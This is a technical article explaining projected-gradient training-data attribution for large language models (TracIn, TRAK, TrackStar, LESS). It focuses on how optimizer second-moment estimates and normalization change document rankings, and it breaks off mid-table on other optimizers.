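# Optimizer-aware and normalized gradients in projected-gradient attribution for language models

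## How projected gradients link a model's output to its training documents

Training-data attribution estimates how much each training example affected a given output of a machine-learning model. For a large language model, the examples are documents or passages, often hundreds of millions, and the output is a short text such as the answer to a question. Developers can use the estimates to trace a wrong answer to its sources or to choose training data for a particular skill. Most methods that can handle this many examples compare gradients, the vectors of derivatives used to adjust a model's parameters during training.

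In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) trained an eight-billion-parameter language model on C4, a public collection of English web text, and looked for the documents behind its answers to several thousand factual prompts. C4 holds 365 million documents and 160 billion tokens, the word pieces that a language model reads and writes. A typical prompt, which serves as the running example here, is "Carleton College is located in the following country:", with the completion "USA". The prompt and completion together form the query. An attribution method scores every document for the query, and the highest-scoring documents are called the query's proponents.

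A document can be a proponent without stating the fact. A page that places Carleton College in the United States is an entailing document for this query, but a page about a different American college that never mentions Carleton might still make "USA" a likelier continuation of the prompt. Influence is the effect that training on a document has on the model's prediction, so it covers both cases. One could measure it directly by deleting the document, retraining from scratch and comparing the two models' probabilities for "USA", but that takes a full pretraining run per document. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) point out in *TRAK* that training models on random subsets of the data and fitting each example's effect by regression still takes thousands of models or more. Gradient methods need only one trained model, or a handful.

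### From one training step to a dot product

The model has parameters $\theta$ and loss $L(z,\theta)$ on an example $z$. For the Carleton query $z_q$, the loss is the negative log probability that the model assigns to "USA" after the prompt. The gradient $\nabla L(z,\theta)$ contains the loss's derivative with respect to each parameter.

Suppose that training step $t$ uses a single document $z_m$ and plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with step size $\eta_t$. The parameters move against the document's gradient:

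$$\theta_{t+1}-\theta_t=-\eta_t\,\nabla L(z_m,\theta_t).$$

The question is what this move does to the query's loss. A first-order Taylor expansion gives

$$L(z_q,\theta_{t+1})\approx L(z_q,\theta_t)+\nabla L(z_q,\theta_t)\cdot(\theta_{t+1}-\theta_t),$$

and substituting the first equation into the second leaves

$$L(z_q,\theta_t)-L(z_q,\theta_{t+1})\approx\eta_t\,\nabla L(z_q,\theta_t)\cdot\nabla L(z_m,\theta_t).$$

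*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduced TracIn, which estimates how much a training step on a document lowers a query's loss by multiplying the step size $\eta_t$ by the dot product of the query and document gradients. The error is of order $\eta_t^2$, so it shrinks quickly as the step size decreases. A positive dot product means that training on the document lowers the query's loss, and a negative one means that training raises it. For example, in a model with two parameters, a query gradient of $(2,-1)$ and a document gradient of $(3,1)$ have a dot product of 5. A step of size 0.01 then lowers the query's loss by about 0.05, which multiplies the probability of "USA" by about 1.05.

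Garima and colleagues tested the first-order approximation on a digit classifier with 240,000 parameters. Across its training steps and 100 test images, the estimated changes in loss had a correlation of 0.978 with the true changes. This is reassuring about the approximation itself, but the network was tiny compared with language models.

A document's influence over a whole training run is the sum of these terms over every step that used it. If one sums the exact changes in loss instead of the approximations, the influences of all documents add up to the total fall in the query's loss between the start and the end of training. Computing the sum step by step would mean replaying the run, so Garima and colleagues replace it with a sum over $k$ saved checkpoints $\theta_{t_1},\dots,\theta_{t_k}$:

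$$\mathrm{TracInCP}(z_m,z_q)=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\eta_i\,\nabla L(z_m,\theta_{t_i})\cdot\nabla L(z_q,\theta_{t_i}).$$

The formula assumes that training visits each document once between checkpoints and holds the step size constant in that interval.

Several of these assumptions fail for real language models. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), a survey of the field, describes training on one example at a time with plain SGD as unrealistic. Batches are easier to account for than the optimizer. The gradient of a batch of $b$ documents is the average of their gradients, so to first order each document's contribution is weighted by $1/b$. The optimizer is harder because a different update rule changes the vector that goes into the expansion.

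*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, notes that using only selected checkpoints may also reduce accuracy. In the digit experiments, scores from one mid-training checkpoint matched the step-by-step scores better than scores from the last checkpoint did, and adding checkpoints improved the match. Garima and colleagues warn that using the final model alone may give noisy results, because gradients become very small once training has converged. Chang and colleagues use only the final checkpoint. Each additional checkpoint would require new gradients for all 365 million documents and another index to store them. With one checkpoint, the step size scales every score equally, so it can be dropped without changing the ranking, and each document then needs only a single dot product.

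### Random projection

Computing that dot product with raw gradients is impractical. At four bytes per number, one gradient of an eight-billion-parameter model takes about 32 gigabytes, so storing 365 million of them would take roughly 12 exabytes. Recomputing the document gradients would avoid the storage but would require a pass over the entire corpus for each query.

Random projection shortens the vectors while roughly preserving their dot products. Let $P$ be a matrix with $d$ rows and one column per parameter, whose entries are independent Gaussian numbers with mean 0 and variance $1/d$. Then $\mathbb{E}[P^\top P]$ is the identity matrix, and for any two gradients $a$ and $b$

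$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Pa)\cdot(Pb)\big]=a^\top\,\mathbb{E}[P^\top P]\,b=a\cdot b.$$

The projected dot product is therefore correct on average, and it varies less as $d$ grows. For two nearly perpendicular gradients, the typical error is $\|a\|\,\|b\|/\sqrt d$, which at $d=65{,}536$ is 1/256 of the product of their lengths.

Each document needs only one gradient computation, and the short projected gradient can be reused for all later queries. The index is still large. Chang and colleagues project to 65,536 dimensions, and their index of 365 million documents takes 87 TB. They say memory kept them from going higher, although the scores of their largest model were still improving with $d$. *LESS* (Xia, Malladi and colleagues, 2024), a method for choosing fine-tuning data, uses only 8,192 dimensions, but it starts from a much shorter gradient. It differentiates only small add-on matrices (LoRA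 adapters) that amount to less than 2% of the parameters of the seven-billion-parameter model studied.

There remains the projection matrix. For eight billion parameters and 65,536 rows, $P$ would have about $5\times10^{14}$ entries. Garima and colleagues found a way around it that uses the shape of the network. Most parameters sit in weight matrices, and a layer with an $m\times n$ weight matrix $W$ computes $y=Wx$ from its input $x$. For a single input vector, the gradient with respect to $W$ is the outer product $\delta x^\top$, where $\delta$ is the gradient with respect to $y$. Instead of flattening this matrix into a vector of $mn$ numbers, one multiplies it from both sides by small random matrices:

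$$P_0\,(\delta x^\top)\,P_1^\top=(P_0\delta)(P_1x)^\top,\qquad P_0\in\mathbb{R}^{\sqrt d\times m},\quad P_1\in\mathbb{R}^{\sqrt d\times n}.$$

The result is a $\sqrt d\times\sqrt d$ matrix, flattened into a vector of length $d$. If $P_0$ and $P_1$ are independent and their entries have variance $1/\sqrt d$, the dot products are again correct on average. The number of operations falls from order $mnd$ to order $(m+n)\sqrt d$. A document's gradient is a sum of outer products, one per token position, and because projection is linear, the projected outer products sum to the projected gradient.

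A feed-forward weight matrix in the eight-billion-parameter model is 4,096 by 16,384. Projecting its gradient to 4,096 dimensions requires about 275 billion random numbers with a plain projection, but only 64 × (4,096 + 16,384), or about 1.3 million, with the two-sided version.

Chang and colleagues apply it to groups of layers. They join the gradients of every four consecutive layers, which turns the model's 32 layers into eight blocks, and treat each block's attention weights and feed-forward weights separately. Each of the sixteen resulting matrices shrinks to 64 × 64 = 4,096 numbers, for a total of 65,536. They leave out only the token embeddings, the table that turns tokens into vectors.

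This saving reduces precision, because the entries of the two-sided result share random numbers and their errors do not average out as well. A blog post, *Explaining TrackStar from Right to Left*, illustrates this with a toy digit classifier and 144 projected dimensions. A training image of the same digit outscored one of a different digit in 86.9% of comparisons with the plain projection and 71.9% with the two-sided one. The post's author says the experiment is meant to aid intuition and is not evidence about language models, for which the plain projection is hardly practical.

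### The autocorrelation matrix

TracIn describes what a training step does. Influence functions, an older method from robust statistics, estimate how the fully trained model would change if one example had been missing. Their formula also contains the two gradients, but with the inverse of the Hessian between them. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the total training loss, and it measures how sharply the loss curves in each direction. For a model with billions of parameters, this matrix is too large to write down or invert.

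TRAK, the method of Park and colleagues, arrives at a workable substitute by treating the network as a linear model. Let $f(z,\theta)$ be some scalar output for example $z$; TRAK uses the log-odds of the correct answer. Near the final parameters $\theta^\star$,

$$f(z,\theta)\approx f(z,\theta^\star)+\nabla f(z,\theta^\star)\cdot(\theta-\theta^\star).$$

In this approximation the network is a logistic regression whose input features are the gradients $\nabla f(z,\theta^\star)$. Statisticians have long had a formula for the effect of leaving one example out of a logistic regression. Park and colleagues project the gradients to $\phi(z)=P\,\nabla f(z,\theta^\star)$, insert them into that formula and drop two factors that made little difference in their tests. Their score for one model is then

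$$\tau(z_m,z_q)=\phi(z_q)^\top R^{-1}\phi(z_m)\,(1-p_m),\qquad R=\sum_{i}\phi(z_i)\,\phi(z_i)^\top,$$

where the sum runs over the training examples and $p_m$ is the model's probability for the correct answer on $z_m$. An example that the model already predicts with near certainty thus gets little weight. The full method averages over several models, each trained on a random subset of the data, and sets small scores to zero.

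$R$ is the autocorrelation matrix of the projected gradients. (The TRAK paper writes it as $\Phi^\top\Phi$ and gives the letter $R$ to one of the discarded factors.) Its role is easiest to see along its eigenvectors $u_k$, the perpendicular directions in which it acts as plain multiplication by a number $\lambda_k$:

$$\phi(z_q)^\top R^{-1}\phi(z_m)=\sum_k\frac{\big(u_k\cdot\phi(z_q)\big)\big(u_k\cdot\phi(z_m)\big)}{\lambda_k}.$$

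Each $\lambda_k$ is the sum of squares of all training gradients along $u_k$. If many documents push the parameters along some direction, its $\lambda_k$ is large and agreement between query and document there gets little weight. With $\lambda_1=100$ and $\lambda_2=1$, a match in the first direction gets one hundredth the weight of an equal match in the second. This weighting fits the leave-one-out question, because deleting one document hardly moves the solution where many documents constrain the parameters. $R$ is linked to curvature because it is a form of the Gauss-Newton approximation to the Hessian, which builds second derivatives from products of first derivatives.

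Garima and colleagues object to using leave-one-out to define influence because it fails on duplicated text. Deleting one of several copies changes almost nothing, although the copies together may have taught the model the fact. They add that influence functions assume a model trained to its optimum, which modern networks rarely reach. Researchers can still use $R$ to correct a TracIn-style dot product without accepting its leave-one-out justification, and later methods mostly do this.

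### What the optimizer keeps

The TracIn derivation assumed that the parameter step is proportional to the gradient. Language models usually train with Adam or a relative of it, for which this is false. Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, define the update through two running averages. With $g_t$ for the gradient of the batch at step $t$ and all operations taken parameter by parameter,

$$m_t=\beta_1m_{t-1}+(1-\beta_1)\,g_t,\qquad v_t=\beta_2v_{t-1}+(1-\beta_2)\,g_t^2,$$

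$$\hat m_t=\frac{m_t}{1-\beta_1^t},\qquad\hat v_t=\frac{v_t}{1-\beta_2^t},\qquad\theta_t=\theta_{t-1}-\alpha\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon}.$$

The first moment $m_t$ averages recent gradients, which smooths out the noise between batches, and the second moment $v_t$ averages their squares. Both start at zero and would be too small early in training, so Adam divides them by $1-\beta_1^t$ and $1-\beta_2^t$ to correct this. Kingma and Ba's default settings keep 90% of the old average at each step for the first moment ($\beta_1$) and 99.9% for the second ($\beta_2$), with a step size $\alpha$ of 0.001. The constant $\epsilon$, set to $10^{-8}$, prevents division by zero. Multiplying every gradient of a parameter by a positive constant scales $\hat m_t$ and $\sqrt{\hat v_t}$ by the same factor, so the step stays the same apart from the effect of $\epsilon$. A parameter with consistently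 large gradients therefore takes steps of about the same size as one with small gradients.

Adam has to store two extra numbers per parameter. Shazeer and Stern (2018), in *Adafactor*, cut this down by leaving out the first moment and keeping the second in compressed form. For an $n\times m$ weight matrix they store a running average $r$ of the row sums of the squared gradients and another, $c$, of the column sums. When the optimizer needs the second moment of the parameter in row $i$ and column $j$, it rebuilds an estimate:

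$$\hat V_{ij}=\frac{r_i\,c_j}{\sum_k r_k}.$$

That takes $n+m$ numbers instead of $nm$, or 20,480 instead of 67 million for the 4,096 by 16,384 matrix. The update then divides the current gradient by $\sqrt{\hat V}$, limits the size of the result and scales the step to the size of the weights.

The reconstruction is exact if every row of the true matrix is a multiple of every other row. Otherwise it blurs differences between entries. For example, if the true second moments are 4 on the diagonal of a 2 × 2 matrix and 0 elsewhere, the estimate is 2 in all four places. In Shazeer and Stern's translation experiments, the compression did almost no harm when the step size was warmed up gradually. The factored version scored 25.4 on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, and the full version scored 25.6. The estimate is therefore good enough to train with, but these scores don't measure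 how accurate it is for individual parameters. That accuracy matters here because Chang and colleagues trained with Adafactor and took the second moments for their attribution method from it.

### The pipeline in one formula

That method, TrackStar, joins the pieces. With $V$ for the optimizer's second-moment estimates, it turns each example $z$, whether document or query, into a vector

$$G(z)=R^{-1/2}\,P_d\,\frac{\nabla L(z,\theta)}{\sqrt V},\qquad\bar G(z)=\frac{G(z)}{\|G(z)\|},$$

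and scores a document by $\bar G(z_m)\cdot\bar G(z_q)$. Using $R^{-1/2}$ on both sides has the same effect as one $R^{-1}$ in the middle, and it lets both examples go through identical steps. The first formula reads from right to left:

| Step | Operation | Size for the 8B model | Design choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differentiate | $\nabla L(z,\theta)$ | about 8 billion numbers | Which function of which tokens to differentiate |
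| Rescale | divide by $\sqrt V$ | about 8 billion numbers | Whether to use the optimizer's second moments |
| Project | multiply by $P_d$ | 65,536 numbers | |
| Correct | multiply by $R^{-1/2}$ | 65,536 numbers | |
| Normalize | divide by $\|G(z)\|$ | 65,536 numbers | Whether to discard the gradient's length |
| Compare | dot product | one score | |

In the first step, the loss for the Carleton query covers only the completion "USA", not the prompt, while the loss for a document covers every token.

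$R$ needs some adaptation at this scale. A full matrix would have 65,536 rows and columns, so Chang and colleagues compute it separately for each of the sixteen blocks of 4,096 dimensions and ignore correlations between blocks, which leaves one sixteenth of the entries. They also found that an $R$ built from training documents alone let through proponents that merely resembled the prompt template. They therefore mix in a second matrix, built from the gradients of the queries:

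$$R=\lambda R_{\text{eval}}+(1-\lambda)R_{\text{train}}.$$

All queries about countries share the words "is located in the following country", so the directions associated with this wording are large in $R_{\text{eval}}$ and lose weight. The weight $\lambda$ is set to 0.90 or 0.99, depending on the corpus, so that roughly the 1,000 strongest of the 65,536 components lose weight. Because the correction depends on the set of queries, someone with a single query and no related ones would have to fall back on $R_{\text{train}}$.

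Earlier methods correspond roughly to the same formula with parts removed. Removing $\sqrt V$, $R$ and the division by length gives the projected form of TracIn at a single checkpoint. TRAK keeps $R$ but omits the other two operations, and it differentiates the log-odds instead of the loss. The method of Xia and colleagues uses the optimizer's moments and scales gradients to unit length, but omits $R$.

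## Dividing gradients by the optimizer's second-moment estimates

TrackStar divides both the query's and the document's gradients by $\sqrt V$. LESS, the data-selection method of Xia and colleagues, rescales only the training example's gradient. The two calculations therefore weight parameters differently and can rank the same documents in opposite orders. *OptiSelect* (Fan, Abdollahpoorrostam and Jaggi, 2026) nevertheless lists the two methods together as correcting for Adam's second moment, and Chang and colleagues describe one of their own ablations as corresponding to LESS, although it divides both gradients.

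### One-sided and two-sided division

The TracIn derivation multiplied the query's gradient by the parameter step. Under Adam, leaving momentum aside for now, a document with gradient $g$ moves parameter $j$ by an amount proportional to $g_j/\sqrt{V_j}$. The query's gradient $q$ enters only as the slope of the query's loss with respect to each parameter, and this slope is the same whichever optimizer takes the step. The predicted fall in the query's loss is therefore proportional to

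$$S_{\text{one}}=\sum_j q_j\,\frac{g_j}{\sqrt{V_j}}.$$

This is the one-sided form, and the product of the two gradients carries the weight $V^{-1/2}$.

The two-sided form comes from influence functions, which place the inverse Hessian between the gradients. If $V$ is a fair estimate of the Hessian's diagonal and one ignores everything off the diagonal, the score becomes

$$S_{\text{two}}=\sum_j \frac{q_j\,g_j}{V_j}=\sum_j\frac{q_j}{\sqrt{V_j}}\cdot\frac{g_j}{\sqrt{V_j}},$$

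with weight $V^{-1}$. Splitting the weight evenly gives TrackStar's division on both sides. Chang and colleagues justify it in this way, as equivalent to using only the diagonal of the Gauss-Newton matrix. They add that the corrected gradients are more faithful to the training process, but that reason supports dividing only the document's gradient.

A model with two parameters shows how much the choice matters. This example applies the two papers' formulas but appears in neither paper. Let $V=(100,1)$ and let the query's gradient be $(10,1)$. Document A has gradient $(20,0)$ and document B has gradient $(0,5)$.

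| Score | Document A | Document B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw dot product | 10 × 20 = 200 | 1 × 5 = 5 |
| One-sided | 10 × 20 / 10 = 20 | 1 × 5 / 1 = 5 |
| Two-sided | 10 × 20 / 100 = 2 | 1 × 5 / 1 = 5 |

The typical gradient sizes are $\sqrt V=(10,1)$. A's gradient is twice the typical size for its parameter, and B's is five times the typical size. The query's gradient is the typical size for both parameters, so the two-sided scores are 2 and 5. The one-sided scores also depend on the slope of the query's loss. Adam would move the first parameter by 2 units for A and the second by 5 units for B, but the query's loss changes ten times as fast along the first.

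The right ranking depends on what one wants to predict. A has more influence on the next Adam step, but B has more influence on a fully trained model whose loss has curvatures of 100 and 1. Adding A would shift that model's first parameter by only 20/100 = 0.2, because moving it further would raise the loss on the other training data more than it lowered the loss on A, and the query's loss would change by 2. Adding B would shift the second parameter by 5 and change the query's loss by 5. Xia and colleagues state that their approach supports counterfactual reasoning about one optimization step at a time, not about the whole training run.

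Both methods then compare gradients by cosine similarity instead of dot product. In the example, A still scores far higher under one-sided division (0.995 against 0.100), but two-sided division ties the documents at 0.707 because each document's gradient is nonzero for only one parameter.

A bad estimate of $V$ also affects the two forms differently. If $V_j$ is four times too large, parameter $j$ gets half the weight it should have in the one-sided form and a quarter in the two-sided form. Neither Chang and colleagues nor Xia and colleagues report a comparison of the two forms with everything else held fixed, so there is no direct evidence on which works better.

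### The update vector in LESS

LESS does not simply divide by $\sqrt V$. It computes the step that Adam would take if the next batch consisted of a single training example. With $g$ for that example's gradient and $m$ and $v$ for the running averages before the step, Xia and colleagues define

$$\Gamma(z)=\frac{\big(\beta_1 m+(1-\beta_1)\,g\big)/(1-\beta_1^t)}{\sqrt{\big(\beta_2 v+(1-\beta_2)\,g^2\big)/(1-\beta_2^t)+\epsilon}}.$$

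The term $\beta_1m$ is momentum from earlier batches, so it is the same for every candidate example. The term $(1-\beta_1)g$ is the candidate's own contribution, weighted at 10% under Adam's default settings. The denominator combines the second moment from earlier batches, weighted at 99.9%, with the candidate's squared gradient, weighted at 0.1%. The two factors containing $t$ are Adam's bias corrections, which are also the same for every candidate.

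At the first step of training, $m$ and $v$ are zero and $\Gamma$ reduces to the sign of each entry of $g$. Xia and colleagues therefore tried using only the sign, which requires no stored averages, but this selected worse training data than using the full vector.

The shared momentum is almost harmless in a dot product. Holding the denominator fixed,

$$q\cdot\Gamma(z)\;\propto\;\beta_1\sum_j\frac{q_jm_j}{\sqrt{v_j}}+(1-\beta_1)\sum_j\frac{q_jg_j}{\sqrt{v_j}}.$$

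The first sum adds the same constant to every candidate's score, and the second is the one-sided score. Only the candidate's own squared gradient in the denominator can change the ranking.

LESS uses a cosine, however, so the constant does not cancel. Xia and colleagues do not discuss this effect, but the running example shows it. Suppose the momentum is $m=(10,0)$, and add a document C with gradient $(-5,0)$. Training on C would raise the query's loss. Without bias corrections and with $v$ fixed at $(100,1)$, the update vectors are $(1.1,0)$ for A, $(0.9,0.5)$ for B and $(0.85,0)$ for C. Their dot products with the query are 11, 9.5 and 8.5, which is the correct order, but their cosines are 0.995, 0.918 and 0.995. C ties with A even though their gradients point in opposite directions, because the momentum outweighs both gradients and the cosine ignores the remaining difference in length.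 In general, the updates for candidates with small gradients resemble the momentum, so their scores approach the cosine between the query and the momentum.

How often momentum dominates the numerator depends on how large an example's gradient is compared with the running averages. A rough estimate assumes that individual gradients scatter widely around an average near zero. Xia and colleagues train with batches of 128, so a typical example's gradient is then about $\sqrt{128}\approx11$ times the size of a batch gradient. The example's own term in the numerator is about $1.1\sqrt v$, while the momentum term is only about $0.2\sqrt v$ because it averages the noise over many batches. Under these assumptions, momentum dominates only for examples whose gradients are less than about a fifth of the typical size. Consistent with this, the measured lengths of $\Gamma$ fall steeply as completions get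 longer, whereas they would be nearly constant if momentum dominated everywhere.

Under the same assumptions, the candidate's squared gradient averages 128 times the squared batch gradient. Even at a weight of 0.1%, it therefore raises the second moment in the denominator by about 13% and shortens the step by about 6%. In a real batch, the other 127 examples would dilute the candidate's contribution.

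A simpler option is to drop momentum and hold $v$ fixed. Fan and colleagues do this for AdamW, the common variant of Adam with weight decay, when they score candidate documents during pretraining. They multiply each gradient by $1/(\sqrt{\hat v}+\epsilon)$ and take the dot product with an unscaled validation gradient, which is again the one-sided form. Dropping momentum loses little because it mostly spreads a gradient's effect over several steps. The gradient has weight 0.1 in the first step, then 0.09, 0.081 and so on, and these weights add up to 1. If $v$ changes slowly, the document's total effect on the parameters is therefore proportional to $g/\sqrt v$, regardless of the existing momentum.

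### V before the projection, R after it

Dividing by $\sqrt V$ has to happen before random projection, because each projected number is a weighted sum over many parameters and can't be rescaled separately for each one. For example, suppose a projection adds up the two entries of a gradient, and $V=(100,1)$. The gradients $(5,0)$ and $(0,5)$ project to 0.5 and 5 if they are divided by $\sqrt V$ first. Without that division, both project to 5, and no later operation on the projected number can recover the difference.

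The autocorrelation matrix $R$ has to be applied after projection because, for eight billion parameters, the full matrix would have about $6\times10^{19}$ entries. Chang and colleagues cite the ability to act on individual parameters as an advantage of $V$ over TRAK, which corrects gradients only after projecting them. They are concerned about outliers, parts of the network whose gradients are so large that they dominate every dot product.

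Outliers also make projected dot products less accurate. The error grows with the lengths of the two vectors, so a few large entries add noise even to dot products they don't contribute to. For the query $(10,1)$ and document B, the typical error is about $50/\sqrt d$ with raw gradients and $9/\sqrt d$ after two-sided division, while the exact dot product is 5 in both cases. One-sided division leaves the error at $50/\sqrt d$ because the large entry is in the query.

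$V$ and $R$ both estimate the second moments of gradients, $V$ for each parameter separately and $R$ for all projected directions jointly. They don't correct for the same thing twice, because $R$ is computed from gradients after the division and so reflects only the second-moment structure that remains. In the example, the second moments after division are 1 for both parameters, so $R$ does not reduce the first one again.

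Without projection, in fact, $V$ would make no difference at all. Chang and colleagues do not give this argument, but it takes only a line of algebra. Let $S$ be the average outer product of the raw training gradients, let $D$ be the diagonal matrix with entries $\sqrt{V_j}$, and assume that $S$ has an inverse. Gradients divided by $\sqrt V$ have the average outer product $D^{-1}SD^{-1}$. Using its inverse as the correction gives

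$$(D^{-1}q)^\top\big(D^{-1}SD^{-1}\big)^{-1}(D^{-1}g)=q^\top S^{-1}g,$$

and $D$ drops out, whether or not $V$ was accurate. When a method uses both corrections, $V$ therefore matters only because projection discards most of the gradient before anyone computes $R$. By shrinking the outliers first, it changes which information survives.

This fits the ablations of Chang and colleagues, in which using both corrections retrieved entailing sentences about as well as using either one. The comparison used an $R$ built from training gradients alone. An $R$ that includes query gradients also suppresses template wording, which $V$ cannot do because it contains no information about the queries.

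### V as an estimate of curvature

The case for two-sided division depends on $V$ resembling the diagonal of the Hessian. This idea dates back to the paper that introduced Adam, in which Kingma and Ba describe the second moment as an approximation to the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix, the average outer product of gradients when the labels are drawn from the model's own predictions. For a language model trained on log probabilities, this matrix equals the Gauss-Newton approximation to the Hessian. Kingma and Ba also remark that Adam adapts more cautiously than natural gradient descent because it takes the square root, which gives $V^{-1/2}$, while natural gradient descent applies the full inverse, which corresponds to $V^{-1}$.

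Training gradients, however, are computed on the tokens that occur in the data, not on tokens sampled from the model. The average of their outer products is called the empirical Fisher, and it can be far from the curvature. Suppose the model chooses between two next tokens and gives probability $p$ to the one that occurs. With respect to that token's logit (the model's unnormalized score for it), the squared gradient is $(1-p)^2$ and the curvature is $p(1-p)$. The curvature is 0.0099 at both $p=0.99$ and $p=0.01$, but the squared gradient is 0.0001 at $p=0.99$, about a hundred times too small, and 0.98 at $p=0.01$, about a hundred times too large.

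If the first token occurs with probability $p$ and the other with probability $1-p$, the average squared gradient is $p(1-p)^2+(1-p)p^2=p(1-p)$, which is exactly the curvature. The approximation should therefore be most accurate for a model whose predicted probabilities match the frequencies in its data. It should be less accurate for text that the model has memorized or predicts badly.

Batching causes a separate discrepancy. Chang and colleagues define $V$ as the average squared gradient of a single example but take it from the optimizer, which saw only averages over batches of 1,024 sequences. If a parameter's gradient has mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ across examples, then for batches of size $b$

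$$\mathbb E[g^2]=\mu^2+\sigma^2,\qquad \mathbb E[g_{\text{batch}}^2]=\mu^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{b}.$$

When the mean gradient $\mu$ is zero for every parameter, the optimizer's second moment is the per-example second moment divided by the batch size $b$. All parameters share this factor, so the ranking stays the same. This is roughly the case at the end of training, when the average gradient is small. But the optimizer's second moment is very sensitive to any mean that remains. Suppose one parameter has $\mu=0$ and another has $\mu=0.1$, both with $\sigma=1$. Their per-example second moments are 1 and 1.01, which would give them nearly equal weights. With batches of 1,024, however, the optimizer records about 0.001 and 0.011, so two-sided division gives the second parameter one eleventh of the first one's weight. Chang and colleagues do not report how often this happens in their models.

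Batching is not a problem for the one-sided form. The optimizer divides its step by the second moment of batch gradients, so this second moment is the right quantity for predicting the step.

Interpreting $V$ as curvature involves two further approximations. A diagonal estimate omits interactions between parameters, which $R$ restores only within the projected space, and Adafactor's compressed estimates lose some of the differences between entries of a weight matrix. Given these approximations, it seems safer to treat two-sided division as standardization, which measures each gradient entry relative to its usual size. This interpretation explains why the division helps with outliers without requiring $V$ to be a good estimate of the Hessian.

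### When the optimizer state is missing

Developers often release a model's weights without the optimizer's running averages. Xia and colleagues had this problem with Llama-2-7B, so they did a short warm-up run. They trained LoRA adapters for four epochs (roughly 420 steps in total) on a random 5% of about 270,000 fine-tuning examples, and saved the model and Adam's averages after each epoch.

These second-moment averages come from training the adapters on the fine-tuning data. That suits LESS, which selects data for the same kind of fine-tuning. It would not suit tracing an answer to pretraining documents, because the averages would come from different parameters and different text. Xia and colleagues found that data selection got worse when they skipped the warm-up, but they also had to switch from Adam updates to plain gradients in that test. The result therefore doesn't show how much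 of the decline came from losing the second moments and how much from not adapting the model first.

The other option is to estimate $V$ afresh by holding the model fixed, computing gradients on a random sample of training data and averaging their squares. The derivations above suggest squaring the gradients of single examples for two-sided division, and the gradients of batches of the original size for one-sided division. If gradients were normally distributed, a sample of 1,000 would determine each entry to within about 4.5%. Real gradients with heavy tails would need a larger sample, but even 100,000 backward passes are far fewer than the 365 million required to index C4.

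*Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source attribution library with the first public implementation of TrackStar. Users can normalize gradients with second moments from either Adam or Adafactor, and the TrackStar pipeline combines an Adam second moment with the mixed autocorrelation matrix. According to the library's *Trackstar* documentation page, a single command runs the whole pipeline, from building the mixed matrix to scoring the documents, and by default downweights 1,000 components, as the original method does. The page's example names a model and two datasets but no optimizer checkpoint, and the command saves a file of normalizers next to the mixed matrix. This suggests that the software can estimate the second moments itself when none are stored.

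### The cost of dividing before projecting

The two-sided projection is efficient because it shortens a layer's input $x$ and output gradient $\delta$ separately and never builds the full gradient matrix. (Here "two-sided" means that the projection multiplies a matrix from the left and the right, which is not what it means for the division.) Dividing by $\sqrt V$ complicates this, because every entry $\delta_ix_j$ needs its own divisor $\sqrt{V_{ij}}$. In general, one must add up the outer products over all tokens, then divide, then project.

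For the 4,096 by 16,384 matrix in Chang and colleagues' model and a document of 2,048 tokens, summing the outer products takes about 137 billion multiplications, compared with 2.7 billion for projecting $x$ and $\delta$ separately. The full gradient matrix also occupies 268 megabytes at four bytes per number, and each document in a batch requires its own, whereas ordinary training requires only one for the whole batch.

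Xia and colleagues can build full gradients because their adapters for Llama-2-7B have only 135 million parameters in total. They compute $\Gamma$ for all of these parameters and project the result.

Adafactor offers a way out for larger models. Its estimate has the form $V_{ij}=r_ic_j/\sum_kr_k$, so its square root splits into a row factor and a column factor:

$$\frac{\delta_i\,x_j}{\sqrt{V_{ij}}}=\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_kr_k}\;\cdot\frac{\delta_i}{\sqrt{r_i}}\cdot\frac{x_j}{\sqrt{c_j}}.$$

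One can divide $\delta$ by $\sqrt r$ and $x$ by $\sqrt c$, then project them separately as before. One can also build the divisions into the two small projection matrices once, after which they add no computation per document. The factor in front differs between weight matrices and has to stay in the calculation. Chang and colleagues say only that they apply the Adafactor estimates efficiently by elementwise multiplication, and they do not describe this shortcut. It would also work for a model trained with Adam if one first replaced the stored $v$ with an estimate from its row and column sums, but this would introduce the blurring mentioned above.

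The shortcut fails for the exact $\Gamma$ of LESS because the denominator contains the candidate's squared gradient, which does not split into row and column factors. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a library that handles this case by keeping a fixed random subset of the gradient's entries, called a mask, instead of using random projection. Each chosen entry is a sum of products $\delta_ix_j$ over the tokens, so the library can compute it without building the full gradient matrix. It applies Adam's formula only to those entries. The formula requires each number to correspond to a specific parameter, and the mask is the only reduction method in the library that preserves this correspondence.

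The mask leaves out most of the gradient. Liu and colleagues used masks of 512 or 8,192 entries per layer and averaged the scores from ten masks. For the large matrix above, a mask of 8,192 would keep one entry in 8,192. If a few entries dominate the dot product, a sample this small will usually miss them. Dividing by $\sqrt V$ makes the entries more similar in size and should reduce this problem, though in the one-sided form the query's outliers remain.

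Liu and colleagues also point out that $\Gamma$ depends on the optimizer's averages at the step when training used the example. Their library therefore computes $\Gamma$ during training, through functions that PyTorch calls on each backward pass, and stores only the rescaled entries. Users can turn off the rescaling for a separate pass over the queries, which gives the one-sided form. The same code supplies the inputs for methods that follow an example's effect through all later AdamW steps.

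### Optimizers other than Adam

If the reason for rescaling is to predict the training step, the formula should change with the optimizer. Fan and colleagues derive a scoring operator for each of five optimizers. It takes a candidate's gradient $g$ to a direction, which they compare with an unscaled validation gradient:

| Optimizer | Direction for a candidate with gradient $g$ |
|---|---|
| AdamW, AdEMAMix | $g/(\sqrt{\hat v}+\epsilon)$ |
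| Sophia | $g/\max(\gamma h,\epsilon)$ |
| Lion | $\mathrm{sign}(\beta m+(1-\beta)g)$ |
| Muon (cheaper version) | $G\,(A^\top A+\epsilon I)^{-1/2}$ |

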